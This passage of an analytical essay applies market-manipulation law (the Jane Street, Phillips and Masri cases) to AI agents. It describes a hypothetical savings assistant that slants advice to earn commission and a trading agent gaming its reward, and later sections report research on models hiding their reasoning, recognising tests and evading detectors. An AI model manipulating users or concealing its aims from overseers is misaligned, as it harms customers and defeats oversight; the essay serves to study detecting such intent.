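With an AI trader, the linked position may be part of the training set-up. Suppose a developer rewards a trading agent every evening according to the market value of its shares. If the agent already owns 5,000 shares, buying another 1,000 just before the close adds £50,000 to the value of the original 5,000, just as the contract did. The firm hasn't gained £50,000, because selling that many shares would push the price back down. But the agent still receives the reward, and anyone searching for suspicious contracts would find none.

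### Connecting the trades to the gain

In *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, Ledgerwood and Carpenter propose looking for three things. The *trigger* is a set of trades that moves a price. The *target* is their name for the linked position, which gains from the move. The *nexus* is the link between the trigger and the target, usually the price itself. Ledgerwood and Carpenter concentrate on triggers that lose money, measuring the loss against what the trader could have earned by trading differently. A trade that shows a profit in the accounts can therefore still count as a loss.

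The main example is a scheme to lower a price. Flats in an area sell for about $500,000, and buyers and sellers rely on an index that averages recent sales. After 19 sales at that price, an owner sells a flat for $100,000, which brings the average of the 20 sales down to $480,000. The owner then buys 50 flats at the new index price. The cheap sale cost the owner $400,000, but the lower price saves $20,000 on each of the 50 flats, or $1 million in total, so the owner gains $600,000.

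A trader can move a market's price without dominating the market. An owner who asks $700,000 for an ordinary flat will find no buyer, because other sellers charge less, but anyone can sell for $100,000. A trader who is willing to lose money therefore has almost no competition, and in the example one sale out of 20 was enough. The plan works only if other sellers keep trusting the index, and a sale this strange might make them suspicious. Many smaller losses would attract less attention.

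In 2006, for example, the hedge fund Amaranth bought a large number of natural gas futures and then sold them during the 30 minutes in which the exchange set the final price. It lost money on these sales, but it held much larger positions elsewhere that gained when the final price fell. It repeated the pattern in the next two months. A judge at the US energy regulator found that Amaranth's trader, Brian Hunter, had designed the sales to lower the price. A court later threw out the regulator's penalty because a different regulator had authority over futures. The court did not rule on whether the judge was right about the trades.

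Ledgerwood and Carpenter admit that finding all three elements doesn't prove manipulation. About half of all trades in a fair market lose money. Companies that use contracts to protect themselves against price changes also enter those contracts before the price moves. A trader can nearly always say that private information made an odd trade look sensible at the time. Ledgerwood and Carpenter therefore require intent, and trades that are unusual as well as loss-making. They expect each element to strengthen the others. A loss that looks like bad luck by itself becomes more suspicious when the same trader held a position 50 times as large that gained from the losing trade.

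Searching for unexplained losses should work better on trading agents than on assistants. The savings assistant's selective messages cost the operator almost nothing to send, so there are no losses to find. The messages are the trigger, the commission is the target and the customer's decision is the nexus, but an overseer would need some other sign that the messages were unusual.

### The Jane Street case

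These questions are hard to answer when the trades are real and the trader contests the allegations, as in a dispute in India. On 3 July 2025, before hearing the firm's side, the regulator SEBI issued an interim order accusing Jane Street, an American algorithmic trading firm, of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) describes the alleged pattern. In the morning, the firm allegedly bought large quantities of futures and the shares in the index, which artificially raised the index, while building up options positions that would gain if the index fell. It then allegedly sold the shares and futures later in the day.

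In Ledgerwood and Carpenter's terms, the morning purchases would be the trigger, the options the target and the index the nexus. The alleged scheme works like the one with the flats, but in the opposite direction. Suppose the purchases lift an index from 100 to 101, and the trader uses options to bet on 5,000 units of the index falling from that level. When the index returns to 100, the options gain about 5,000, which can easily exceed the loss on the shares.

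SEBI barred Jane Street from the market until it deposited 48.43 billion rupees (4,843 crore), the amount SEBI alleged the firm had gained unlawfully. Jane Street paid the money into an escrow account and SEBI lifted the ban, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

Jane Street denies manipulation and repeated its denial before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). In July 2025 it had told its staff that the trading was basic index arbitrage, which means buying the cheaper of two related assets and selling the more expensive one until their prices come back into line. If the options implied a higher index than the share prices did, an arbitrageur would also buy the shares and bet against the index through options in the same morning, so the pattern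 alone fits both arbitrage and manipulation. To tell them apart, it would help to know whether the two sides of the trade were roughly equal in size, as an arbitrageur would normally keep them, and whether the gap between the prices existed before the firm started buying.

According to Kochuveedan, Jane Street also told the tribunal that two earlier surveillance reports had found no evidence of manipulation, one by the National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and one by SEBI's own surveillance department in December 2024. Both covered trading from January 2023 to April 2024, while SEBI's order also covered trading up to March 2025, which could contain evidence that the earlier reviewers never saw. But if Jane Street has described the reports correctly, reviewers looking at many of the same trades reached opposite conclusions, even though they were examining long periods of trading and not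 single orders.

In the current appeal, Jane Street wants SEBI's order logs, including times, prices, quantities and the traders on the other side. SEBI replied that it had already handed over the material it relied on, and that the other traders' identities were irrelevant because it had not accused anyone of colluding with the firm. That is a reasonable answer to the question of what Jane Street was trying to do, but it is less convincing on how far Jane Street moved the index, because estimating the baseline requires knowing what everyone else was buying and selling at the time.

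On 7 October 2026 the tribunal asked SEBI to specify what it had shared with Jane Street beyond its legal duty, as Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026) reported. On 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents. It has not ruled on whether the trades were manipulative, and SEBI says it is still investigating.

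## Should a trader's intent decide whether ordinary trades are manipulation?

SEBI and Jane Street disagree mainly about why the firm traded, since an arbitrageur and a manipulator could place the same orders. Under an *intent test*, conduct is manipulation if its purpose was to manipulate. American judges have disagreed since at least 1991 over whether a manipulative purpose is enough when every trade is real. The clearest recent case is *United States v. Phillips* (2025), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. It concerned a hedge fund manager who told his banker exactly what he was trying to do.

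### Selling $725 million to move a price

In October 2017, when a dollar was worth about 14 South African rand, Neil Phillips, co-founder of the British hedge fund Glen Point Capital, expected Cyril Ramaphosa to become leader of South Africa's ruling party in December. He expected the rand to strengthen when that happened. The fund spent about $2 million on an option that would pay $20 million if the exchange rate fell below 12.50 rand to the dollar at any time up to 2 January 2018. The payout was all or nothing, whereas in the earlier example of the contract on a closing price, every extra purchase increased the payout.

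Ramaphosa won on 18 December. The rate fell to 12.52 that day and then went back up to about 12.80. Two days later, Phillips told an employee that they might need to push the rate down themselves.

He did so at about midnight London time on 26 December, when the European and American markets were closed and few people were trading. He told a banker in Singapore that he aimed to "trade thru" the 12.50 barrier and would accept whatever price buyers offered. He first sold $25 million, which moved the rate from about 12.58 to 12.5675. He sold another $50 million, then $200 million, then batches of $100 million until the rate reached 12.499. He then told the banker to stop and send proof of the price. In less than an hour, he had sold $725 million for about 9 billion rand.

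The fund could afford to lose money on the currency. The rate soon rebounded to 12.545. Even if the fund had sold every dollar at the lowest rate and bought them all back at 12.545, it would have lost less than $2.7 million, against a payout of $20 million. In fact, the fund kept its rand. By 28 December the rate was 12.2678, and the fund had a second option with a barrier at 12.25, so it sold another $35 million to push the rate through that barrier too. A few hours later, Phillips gave instructions to sell most of the rand.

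A New York jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud. The sentencing guidelines recommended 78 to 97 months in prison. The judge instead fined him $1 million and sentenced him to two years of supervised release and time served, which included a month in harsh conditions in a Spanish prison.

On appeal, Phillips pointed out that he had made his trades in the ordinary currency market, most of which Congress had chosen not to regulate directly. The Second Circuit replied that the option was regulated, and that real currency trades could be used to defraud whoever had to pay out on it. The court accepted that lawful and manipulative trades are often hard to tell apart on an open market, but held that the intent to deceive distinguishes them. The trial judge had told the jury that a trade is manipulative if the trader designed it to deceive others by sending a false price signal. Phillips had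 to have made his sales in order to move the rate and defraud the other side of the option, not merely known that they would move it.

Phillips also argued that prosecutors had to prove he created an artificial price. The court disagreed because prosecutors had charged him under a fraud provision that Congress added in 2010, which requires an intent to deceive but no effect on the price. The government still has to prove an artificial price under an older ban on price manipulation.

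### How judges came to accept the test

The same court was much less confident in John Mulheren's appeal. Prosecutors argued that his firm's purchases of Gulf & Western shares were criminal if his only aim was to raise the price to $45 for Ivan Boesky. McLaughlin (1991), in *United States of America v. John A. Mulheren, Jr*, expressed "misgivings" about this view. He assumed for the sake of argument that it was correct, but still overturned the conviction because the evidence of intent was too weak.

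Prosecutors had not shown that Mulheren knew Boesky owned the shares. Boesky's remark about $45 might have been a tip to buy, and nobody got him to explain it at the trial. Mulheren also needed some of the shares he bought, because the evening before he had agreed to sell a broker 25,000 that he did not own.

McLaughlin also relied on the trades themselves. The firm lost money, which he thought a manipulator was unlikely to want, and its last order was for 25,000 shares when 5,000 would have been enough to reach $45. Both facts are weaker evidence of innocence than they seem. The loss proves little because the linked position was Boesky's, not the firm's, and if courts treat buying too much as a sign of innocence, a careful manipulator has a reason to do it.

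Ten years later, another appeals court rejected the argument that losing money shows a trader didn't intend to manipulate the price. Global America, a brokerage, had sold shares in an Alaskan vodka producer called Mountaintop to the public in June 1990. It then kept the price up for months by bidding high and buying whatever other people wanted to sell. When Global closed in January 1991, the price fell by about 75% in a day. Global's chairman, Michael Markowski, and its trader, Joseph Riccio, argued that buying from real customers with real money could not be manipulation, and that losing $1.4 million showed they hadn't intended any.

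Williams (2001), in *Michael J. Markowski and Joseph F. Riccio v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, wrote that a trader who loses money may still have been trying to manipulate the market. The firm, Global, also had other stocks to protect. Riccio had told a colleague that if Global lowered its bid for one stock, customers would sell all the others it supported.

Williams admitted that the line is hard to draw. A manipulator and an overly enthusiastic investor may both bid high and buy a huge number of shares with little evidence that they are worth the price. But Congress had banned any series of trades that moves a share's price if the purpose is to get other people to buy or sell, so the SEC, the US securities regulator, could reasonably treat purpose as enough to make such trades manipulation. Williams was deferring to the SEC's reading of the law. The Supreme Court told judges to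 stop doing this in 2024, so a court that considered the question afresh today would have to interpret the statute itself.

A third appeals court took the opposite view in the same year. It held that real trades are manipulation only if the trader also puts false information into the market or creates a false impression of activity, for example by hiding who is selling.

Holwell (2007) had to choose between these positions in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Masri*. Moisés Saba Masri, a Mexican investor, had sold options that could oblige him to buy 860,000 shares in the broadcaster TV Azteca at $5 each if the price was below $5 when the options expired. In the final ten minutes of the last trading day, his broker bought 200,000 shares, which was 75% of that day's buying. The shares closed above $5, so Saba did not have to buy the 860,000.

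Holwell decided that the SEC did not have to show any extra deception, but did have to prove that Saba would not have bought the shares without the manipulative intent. He reasoned that if a trader would have bought the shares anyway, the purchase does not make the price artificial. He thought the evidence against Saba might be weak but left the question for trial, because Saba's explanations were open to doubt. For instance, Saba said he wanted shares to deliver under a different set of options, but he already had about two million shares in the same account.

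Holwell dismissed the case against the broker, who had arranged every purchase in the series, because there was no evidence that he knew about the $5 options. Saba had given one instruction by telephone and left the office, and only Saba's intent was still in question.

### Traders with more than one reason

Phillips said he also had an ordinary reason to buy rand. The option paid a fixed sum, so after the payout the fund would gain nothing more from it if the rand kept rising. Buying rand would replace that exposure. He wanted the judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if deception was his *sole* intent. The judge instead used a version of Holwell's test and asked whether Phillips would have traded at the same times and in the same amounts without the intent to deceive.

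The choice of standard can decide a case. Suppose a trader has a contract that pays more when a share closes higher. The trader buys 1,000 shares just before the close, partly to raise the price and partly because the shares may be useful. The verdict depends on what the trader would have done without the wish to move the price:

| Without that wish, the trader would have bought | Sole intent | Primary intent | But-for intent |
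|---|---|---|---|
| no shares | manipulation | manipulation | manipulation |
| the same shares the next morning | lawful | depends on the stronger reason | manipulation |
| the same shares at the same time | lawful | depends on the stronger reason | lawful |

A sole-intent rule is easy to evade, because almost any trader can find some use for the shares. A primary-intent rule requires a jury to weigh motives, and could make a trade illegal even if it would have happened anyway. The but-for rule avoids both problems. It also replaces part of the question about the trader's mind with a question about what the trader would otherwise have done, which past trading can help answer. But if the rule covers only whether the trader would have bought the shares at all, the person in the second row can say yes. The instruction in Phillips's case also covered timing and amounts, so it would apply to that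 person.

The Second Circuit approved that instruction and said it knew of no case in which a court had required sole intent for this kind of fraud. However, *Intent-Based Theory Of Liability In Hwang Creates Ambiguity*, by the former prosecutor Imperatore (2024), cites one, a 2017 manipulation trial in which a New York judge told the jury to look for sole intent and the prosecution did not object.

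Hedging makes the problem harder because the trader has an obvious legitimate reason to trade. The Second Circuit's *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021) concerned notes Credit Suisse had sold to investors. The notes gained value when the stock market was calm and lost value when it was volatile. The bank hedged by buying futures that rise with expected volatility. According to the investors, whose account the court had to accept at that stage of the case, this hedging had already driven up the price of the futures and pushed down the value of the notes on three occasions. The bank nevertheless offered another 16.3 million notes in January 2018.

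On 5 February 2018 the stock market fell by 4.1%, and the notes dropped from $108.37 to $72.59 during normal trading. In the next 15 minutes, the bank bought more than 105,000 futures, roughly a quarter of the market, and the notes fell to just over $4. A fall that large allowed the bank to redeem the notes cheaply. The investors put their losses at $1.8 billion and the bank's profit at at least $475 million.

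If a court applied the but-for rule only to those 15 minutes, the bank would have a good defence, because a bank with that much exposure would probably have hedged that afternoon whatever it hoped would happen to the notes. But the investors allege a longer scheme, in which the bank sold millions of extra notes because it knew its next hedge would wreck their value. Applying the rule to that scheme means also asking whether the bank would have sold the extra notes without a manipulative purpose, and the answer may differ from the answer for the futures purchases. Anyone who reviews a trajectory must similarly choose where the relevant series begins.

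The court let the investors' manipulation claim go ahead. The bank had warned buyers that its hedging might affect the notes, but that was not enough to protect it, according to Katten's *Second Circuit Opinion Allows Market Manipulation Claims Based on Hedging Activity* (2021). The investors have not yet proved their allegations, and they filed a new version of their claims in Set Capital's *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (March 2026).

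Prosecutors asked for an even broader rule in the case of Bill Hwang, founder of the investment firm Archegos, which collapsed in March 2021. They argued that the intent to defraud did not have to be Hwang's only intent, or even his main one. They alleged that he had his traders buy hundreds of thousands of shares in short periods to affect closing prices, bid above the market price in the last minutes of the day, and trade before the market opened, when each order would move the price more. According to Imperatore, all the trades appear to have been completed. Taken literally, the prosecutors' rule would count all three rows of the table as manipulation.

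A jury convicted Hwang, but the case is a poor test of how juries treat real trades alone, because prosecutors also accused him of lying to banks to borrow the money, and two of his employees had pleaded guilty and were cooperating. His conviction still stood in December 2025, when he was serving an 18-year sentence and had asked the court to cancel its order that he compensate the victims, according to Law360's *USA v. Hwang*. The Second Circuit's September 2025 ruling in a dispute about Archegos concerned investors' claims against banks, not Hwang's own appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025).

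### Why purpose is an attractive dividing line

A pension fund that must buy a million shares today knows that it will push up the price. If the law banned every trade that moves a price, the fund could not legally buy the shares. An intent test protects the fund because it distinguishes knowing that a trade will move the price from trading in order to move it. Holwell noted that a House of Representatives report on the 1934 securities law drew the same distinction. The test also covers traders who try to manipulate a price and fail, and it can cover traders who tell no lies.

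Leder (2023), in *Gaming The System*, thinks the last point is the strongest reason to adopt an intent test. In January 2021, many small investors bought shares in GameStop, a struggling chain of video game shops, and some said openly that they wanted to hurt the hedge funds betting against it. The price rose by about 2,700% from its low on 8 January to its high on 28 January. A court that required an unlawful act in addition to intent would have little basis for holding these buyers liable. Leder argues that an intent test would make many of them liable.

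But the answer depends on which intent the law requires. The GameStop buyers meant to move the price and said so on a public forum. Phillips's jury heard that a trade is not manipulative when the market is fully aware of its terms and purposes, so a similar jury might well acquit the GameStop buyers. Mulheren's prosecutors thought an intent to move the price was enough. Requiring an intent to deceive would cover fewer trades, and it seems closer to what is wrong with manipulation. The savings assistant, for example, is troubling largely because the customer does not know about the commission.

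### Objections to the test

In *Open Market Manipulation*, Millar and Pantano, lawyers who defend firms against manipulation charges, accuse regulators of acting as "Thought Police". They argue that an order states only that somebody will trade a certain quantity at a certain price, so it can't be a lie about motive. A firm's compliance staff can consider in advance whether a trade might distort the price, but they can only guess what motive a regulator will later infer. Like Fischel and Ross, Millar and Pantano expect an intent test to discourage honest trading. They would therefore require proof that the trades controlled the price or made it artificial. A court reasoned similarly in 2018 when it rejected the CFTC's case against the trading firm DRW.

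The complaint about punishing thoughts is not very convincing. Phillips would have committed no crime if he had only hoped that the rand would rise. The law often treats the same act differently according to its purpose. For example, leaving a restaurant with somebody else's coat may be theft or a mistake. The worry about honest traders is more serious, but it is a worry about wrong verdicts. If courts always applied the but-for rule correctly, it would discourage only trades that nobody had an honest reason to make in that way. Courts will sometimes make mistakes, and a trader deciding whether to place a large order at the close has to allow for that.

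Imperatore adds that the test is circular, since it says that traders manipulate if they intend to manipulate. That is a fair criticism of some versions, but the bad intent can be described without the word "manipulate". Fischel and Ross did so in the article where they doubted the need for any ban. Under their definition, which Holwell quotes, a manipulator means to push the price in some direction, does not believe it would go that way otherwise, and profits only from the power to move it. This is precise but may be too narrow. Phillips had bet $2 million of the fund's money that the rand would strengthen by itself, so he could argue that he did not meet the second condition.

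His case also illustrates Fletcher's objection that intent does not explain how real trades hurt anyone. Two days after the rate touched 12.499, it stood at 12.2678, and the option still had five days to run. Unless his own trading caused that later fall, the option would have paid $20 million anyway, and the bank on the other side lost almost nothing because of him. Phillips couldn't have known this on 26 December, so it makes no difference under an intent test. One reply is that the bank lost the chance to refuse to pay. Bankers from Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan testified that knowing the other side was trading deliberately to trigger an option would be important and could affect whether they paid. That harm is real but hard to quantify. The sentencing judge thought the official loss of $18 million overstated how serious the offence was.

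The most practical objection to an intent test is that it depends on traders being careless about what they say and write. Prosecutors had Phillips's calls and chats, in which he described his aim and called the rand he had bought "this shit". The SEC had evidence from Global's own staff. In Mulheren's case the best evidence was one ambiguous remark, and he went free. In 2008 the law firm Akin Gump published advice that clients should document legitimate strategies and avoid colourful language in emails. A manipulator who follows that advice leaves records that suggest a legitimate purpose.

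The trades can still be evidence of intent. Phillips sold at midnight on a holiday, took any price, stopped as soon as the rate crossed the barrier and got rid of most of the rand soon after the second option paid. An investor who wanted rand would have been more likely to wait for a busier market and a better price. The evidence depends on the whole series of trades and the options, and no single currency sale would have revealed much. Holwell made a related point about Saba, whose purchases came at the end of a single day. He thought the timing proved little because many people trade just before the close, but that the same behaviour on many days would be stronger evidence of intent.

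## Can an overseer establish what an AI system intends?

Neil Phillips told his banker on calls what he was trying to do, and those calls helped convict him. A trading program that finds the same strategy by trial and error leaves no such evidence, and its builder may never have wanted it to manipulate anything. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, warned that this could be a problem for the CFTC, where he worked, because the regulator must prove a culpable state of mind in many of its civil cases. The CFTC had already acted against high-speed trading firms for banging the close and similar practices, but in those cases humans had apparently directed the trading, or the firms had admitted as much when they settled.

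Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, describes a trader, Michael Coscia, who used a program for *spoofing*, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them. The case against Coscia relied on the programmer, who testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". Bathaee then imagines a program whose designer gives no such instruction. The designer gives the program share prices, news feeds and a Twitter account, and sets it the goal of maximising profit. The program learns to place and withdraw orders rapidly and to repost news articles before and after it trades. It makes money, but the designer can't tell what the reposts are for. When one of the shares crashes and the program profits, investors sue, and the designer replies truthfully that he never meant to move any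 price. Bathaee thinks programs have no intent of their own, so an intent test would leave nobody liable.

Both lawyers try to get round the problem by looking at how closely people supervised the system. Scopino considers charging firms with a failure to supervise, which can cover the employees who set up and monitor a trading system. Bathaee would keep the usual intent tests where an AI system only helps a person to decide. Where it acts alone, liability would depend on how transparent the system was, what limits its users placed on it and how carefully they monitored it. The problem also varies by country. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the US but not in the UK.

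### Whose intent?

An overseer can investigate the intent of the developer that trained a system, the company that deployed it, or the system itself. If the savings assistant's deployer instructed it to push customers towards the bond, the deployer intended the steering and used the assistant to do it. If the developer trained the assistant on completed sales, knowing from earlier versions that this produced slanted advice, the evidence is in the developer's records. If neither company wanted or expected the slant, the only intent left to find is the assistant's, and courts cannot convict an AI system.

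Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, argues that establishing an AI system's intent would be useful. Courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it, and an operator with a workable test for its assistant's intent would find it harder to plead ignorance. But a finding of intent would not make the operator an accomplice, because a person can be an accomplice only to a crime, and under present law an algorithm can't commit one.

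The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* illustrates how courts have handled this question so far. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led to trades at about 250 times the going rate, which benefited the trading firm B2C2. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that B2C2 had knowingly profited from a mistake. B2C2's programmer had set the price nine months earlier, as a fallback for times when the program had no market data. The court decided that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's when he wrote the program, because the program always gave the same output for the same input. It rejected Quoine's argument because nobody could show he knew that the price would only ever be accepted by mistake. That approach would help little with the savings assistant if it had learned its sales technique after its programmers had finished their work.

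### Definitions that do not need a mind

Ashton builds a definition of intent out of criminal law and makes no claim that the algorithm is conscious. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer whether the result has happened.
- By its own estimate, its action could cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or it had other actions available that it thought less likely to cause the result.

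An agent can intend a result that is unlikely or that never happens. An assassin who fires from a great distance intends to kill even if the shot will probably miss. Ashton also defines *oblique intent*, which covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain. Someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths.

The last part of the fourth condition is very broad. A dental patient would directly intend the pain, because they could have avoided it by staying at home, yet Ashton treats that pain as a side effect. An honest savings adviser would intend every sale, because saying nothing would have made each one less likely. This isn't wrong, since a good adviser may well want a customer to buy a suitable bond, but an overseer needs to know whether the assistant chose *slanted* messages in order to make the sale.

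Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a more precise way to ask that. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. Let U(a) be the value the agent expects from its action a. Let U(a′ | O as under a) be the value it would expect from a different action a′ if the outcome O nevertheless turned out just as it would have under a. The agent intends to affect O if, for some alternative a′,

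U(a′ | O as under a) ≥ U(a),

so that once O is taken care of, the agent has no reason left to prefer a.

Suppose the assistant gets 10 points for a bond sale and 2 points for balanced advice. Slanted messages produce a sale 60% of the time and balanced ones 30%. Slanted messages therefore earn 6 points on average and balanced ones earn 3 + 2 = 5, so the assistant slants. Now suppose sales happen 60% of the time whatever it writes. Balanced messages would then earn 6 + 2 = 8 points on average, while slanted ones would still earn 6. The assistant would switch to balanced messages, so it was slanting them to affect the sale.

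An overseer's conclusion about what an AI system intends depends on which alternatives the overseer considers. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Similarly, an overseer who compares an AI system's slanted messages with silence will learn little about whether the system intended the slant, and should compare them with balanced advice instead.

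A second complication is that an agent may have two reasons to act, either of which would be enough. Taking away one reason doesn't change what the agent does, so a simple version of the test would find that the agent intended neither result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the overseer fix several outcomes together, using the smallest set that removes the agent's reason to act. This can give a different answer from the but-for rule in Phillips's case. A trader who would have bought the same shares at the same time for an honest reason passes the but-for rule. But if the wish to move the price would also have been enough by itself, the trader intended to move it under the formal definition.

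### Watching what changes

Applying these definitions of intent requires knowing the agent's beliefs and goals, which an overseer usually can't see. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar definition and adds a version based on behaviour. If the agent acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed, the outcome was one of its reasons for the original action.

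Researchers tested the intent of a program that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the end, so collecting the coin had not been its reason for going there. A second program, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

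Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana first, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. So it intended the user to say "banana", not just to name a fruit.

In another example that went wrong, Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 for help with a text about explosives, and it helped. When they added a sentence in which the user claimed to know the information already, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user about explosives. More likely, the new sentence alerted it to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches the agent's real reasons if the agent always makes the best choice after any change and never changes its behaviour without something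 to gain. That proof doesn't fully cover language models, because a change of wording can alter their answers for unrelated reasons.

### Changing the savings assistant's incentives

An overseer can use the same method on the savings assistant. The overseer first chooses something to measure that should stay the same if the advice is honest, such as how often the assistant warns that easy-access rates can fall. That warning is equally true whichever product pays commission. The overseer also counts how often the assistant mentions the bond's withdrawal penalty before the customer has decided.

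Next, the overseer removes the commission and tells the assistant so. If the assistant now mentions the penalty early and asks whether the customer might need the money, the commission was probably affecting its advice. The overseer can also move the commission to an easy-access account, which helps rule out that the assistant was merely reacting to changed instructions.

Finally, the overseer can test a case where the customer already holds as much of the bond as the issuer allows and has another £20,000 to invest. Even an honest assistant would stop recommending the bond, because it can't sell her any more, so that change proves nothing. But an honest assistant would have no reason to describe easy-access accounts differently.

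| Change | Assistant that pursues the commission | Assistant with a fixed habit of favouring the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing pays commission | slant disappears | slant remains |
| An easy-access account pays commission | slant reverses | slant remains |
| The customer can't buy more of the bond | slant disappears | slant may remain |

One conversation under each condition is not enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the assistant gives the warning in 60% of conversations with the commission and 40% without it, the overseer needs about 100 conversations of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the figures are 55% and 50%, the overseer needs about 1,600 of each. An overseer who can run the assistant repeatedly can collect these conversations cheaply, but the comparison can't be made from one customer's transcript.

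The second column of results is harder to interpret. Suppose the developer rewarded completed sales during training, and the operator never told the assistant about the commission. The assistant no longer receives that reward when it talks to customers, so the developer can't remove it to see whether the advice changes. The assistant's slant looks like a sincere but mistaken opinion about bonds. To find out where the slant came from, the developer would have to train a second copy with equal rewards for every product and compare the two. If the second copy gave balanced advice, the comparison would show that the reward caused the slant, but not that the first assistant was pursuing anything.

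### Reasoning, internal states and rewards

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may seem to give overseers evidence like Phillips's calls to his banker. In another version of the banana game, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write down its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first. A similar note about the bond's commission would be strong evidence of intent. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that a monitor caught much more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions.

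The absence of such a note is much weaker evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. Among cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using the hint in 25% and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. An assistant trained on sales is in a similar situation, and could have learned to favour the bond without ever mentioning the commission.

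Looking inside the system might avoid this problem. Ashton quotes a judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head to see what he intended, and points out that people can open up an algorithm. But some algorithms contain no explicit prediction of the effects of their actions. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that a program playing capture-the-flag had internal patterns corresponding to the state of the flag, and that a language model trained on records of a board game had learned to track the board. A pattern corresponding to "the customer will buy" would not be enough to show that the savings assistant intended to manipulate the customer, since an honest adviser also predicts what customers will do. The overseer would have to show that changing the prediction changed the messages. The system's concepts may also differ from human ones, in which case, Carroll and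 colleagues warn, its planning may not look like planning to influence anyone.

Evidence about the training reward is useful because it doesn't depend on what the system writes or how it behaves in a test. If the developer's records show that only completed sales earned a reward, the assistant had an incentive to steer users toward buying. It may still not have learned to do so, perhaps because it had too little training. A system can also manipulate people without that incentive, by imitating manipulative writing in its training data.

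A weakness of the changed-incentive check is that the system may recognise it as a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. More capable models released since then should be better at this. An assistant that suspects a test may give balanced advice whether or not a product pays commission, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that the commission made no difference. If the assistant's warnings do shift when the commission moves from one product to another, that result is more trustworthy, because suspicion of a test doesn't readily explain the shift.

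### Looking for intent in the conversation

Most overseers of deployed assistants will have little besides transcripts. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, tested how well a language model could identify bad intent from a conversation. They instructed some assistants to lead users towards poor decisions and others to be helpful. The users were also language models, with invented personalities, and faced eight kinds of decision, from investing money to reporting misconduct at work. The detector was given prompts designed to make it consider intent, and answered yes or no to whether the assistant's intent was bad.

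The detector made zero or almost zero false accusations, but it missed an average of 73% of the malicious assistants. Its accusations are therefore much more informative than its acquittals. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 assistants are malicious. The detector catches 27 of them and passes the other 73 along with the 900 honest ones. An assistant that passes still has a 7.5% chance of being malicious, compared with 10% before the check.

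Pi and colleagues then asked the detector for a score from 0 to 10 and counted anything above a low threshold of 2 as manipulation. The share it missed fell to 20%. But lowering a threshold usually produces more false alerts, so an overseer would have to measure those before relying on the improvement. With 900 honest assistants and 100 manipulative ones, a false-alert rate of even 10% would mean 90 wrong accusations alongside 80 correct ones.

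The detector did best on financial decisions, possibly because the malicious assistants' misleading investment claims and pressure were easy to spot. The savings assistant uses neither. It is more like the malicious assistants that planned before they spoke, which received lower manipulation scores and met less resistance from the simulated users. These conversations also lasted only a turn or two, so they provide little evidence about a slant spread over twelve messages. And every malicious assistant was explicitly told to mislead, which may not be true of real assistants that steer their users.

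### What a finding of intent can support

If the assistant's warnings change depending on which product earns the commission, and do so over hundreds of conversations, an overseer has good reason to say that it slants its advice to earn the commission. That would justify withdrawing the assistant or removing information about commissions from its instructions. The pattern would not show that the operator or the developer wanted the slant, but an operator that received the results and kept the assistant running could no longer say it didn't know about the slant.

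Failing to find intent supports a much weaker conclusion than finding it, and even a perfect investigation would miss some steering. Mizuta's trader manipulated a market by following a fixed list of 800 actions. The trader observed and predicted nothing, so it could not meet Ashton's conditions. It would also pass the behavioural test, because it would place the same orders even if the price were guaranteed to rise.

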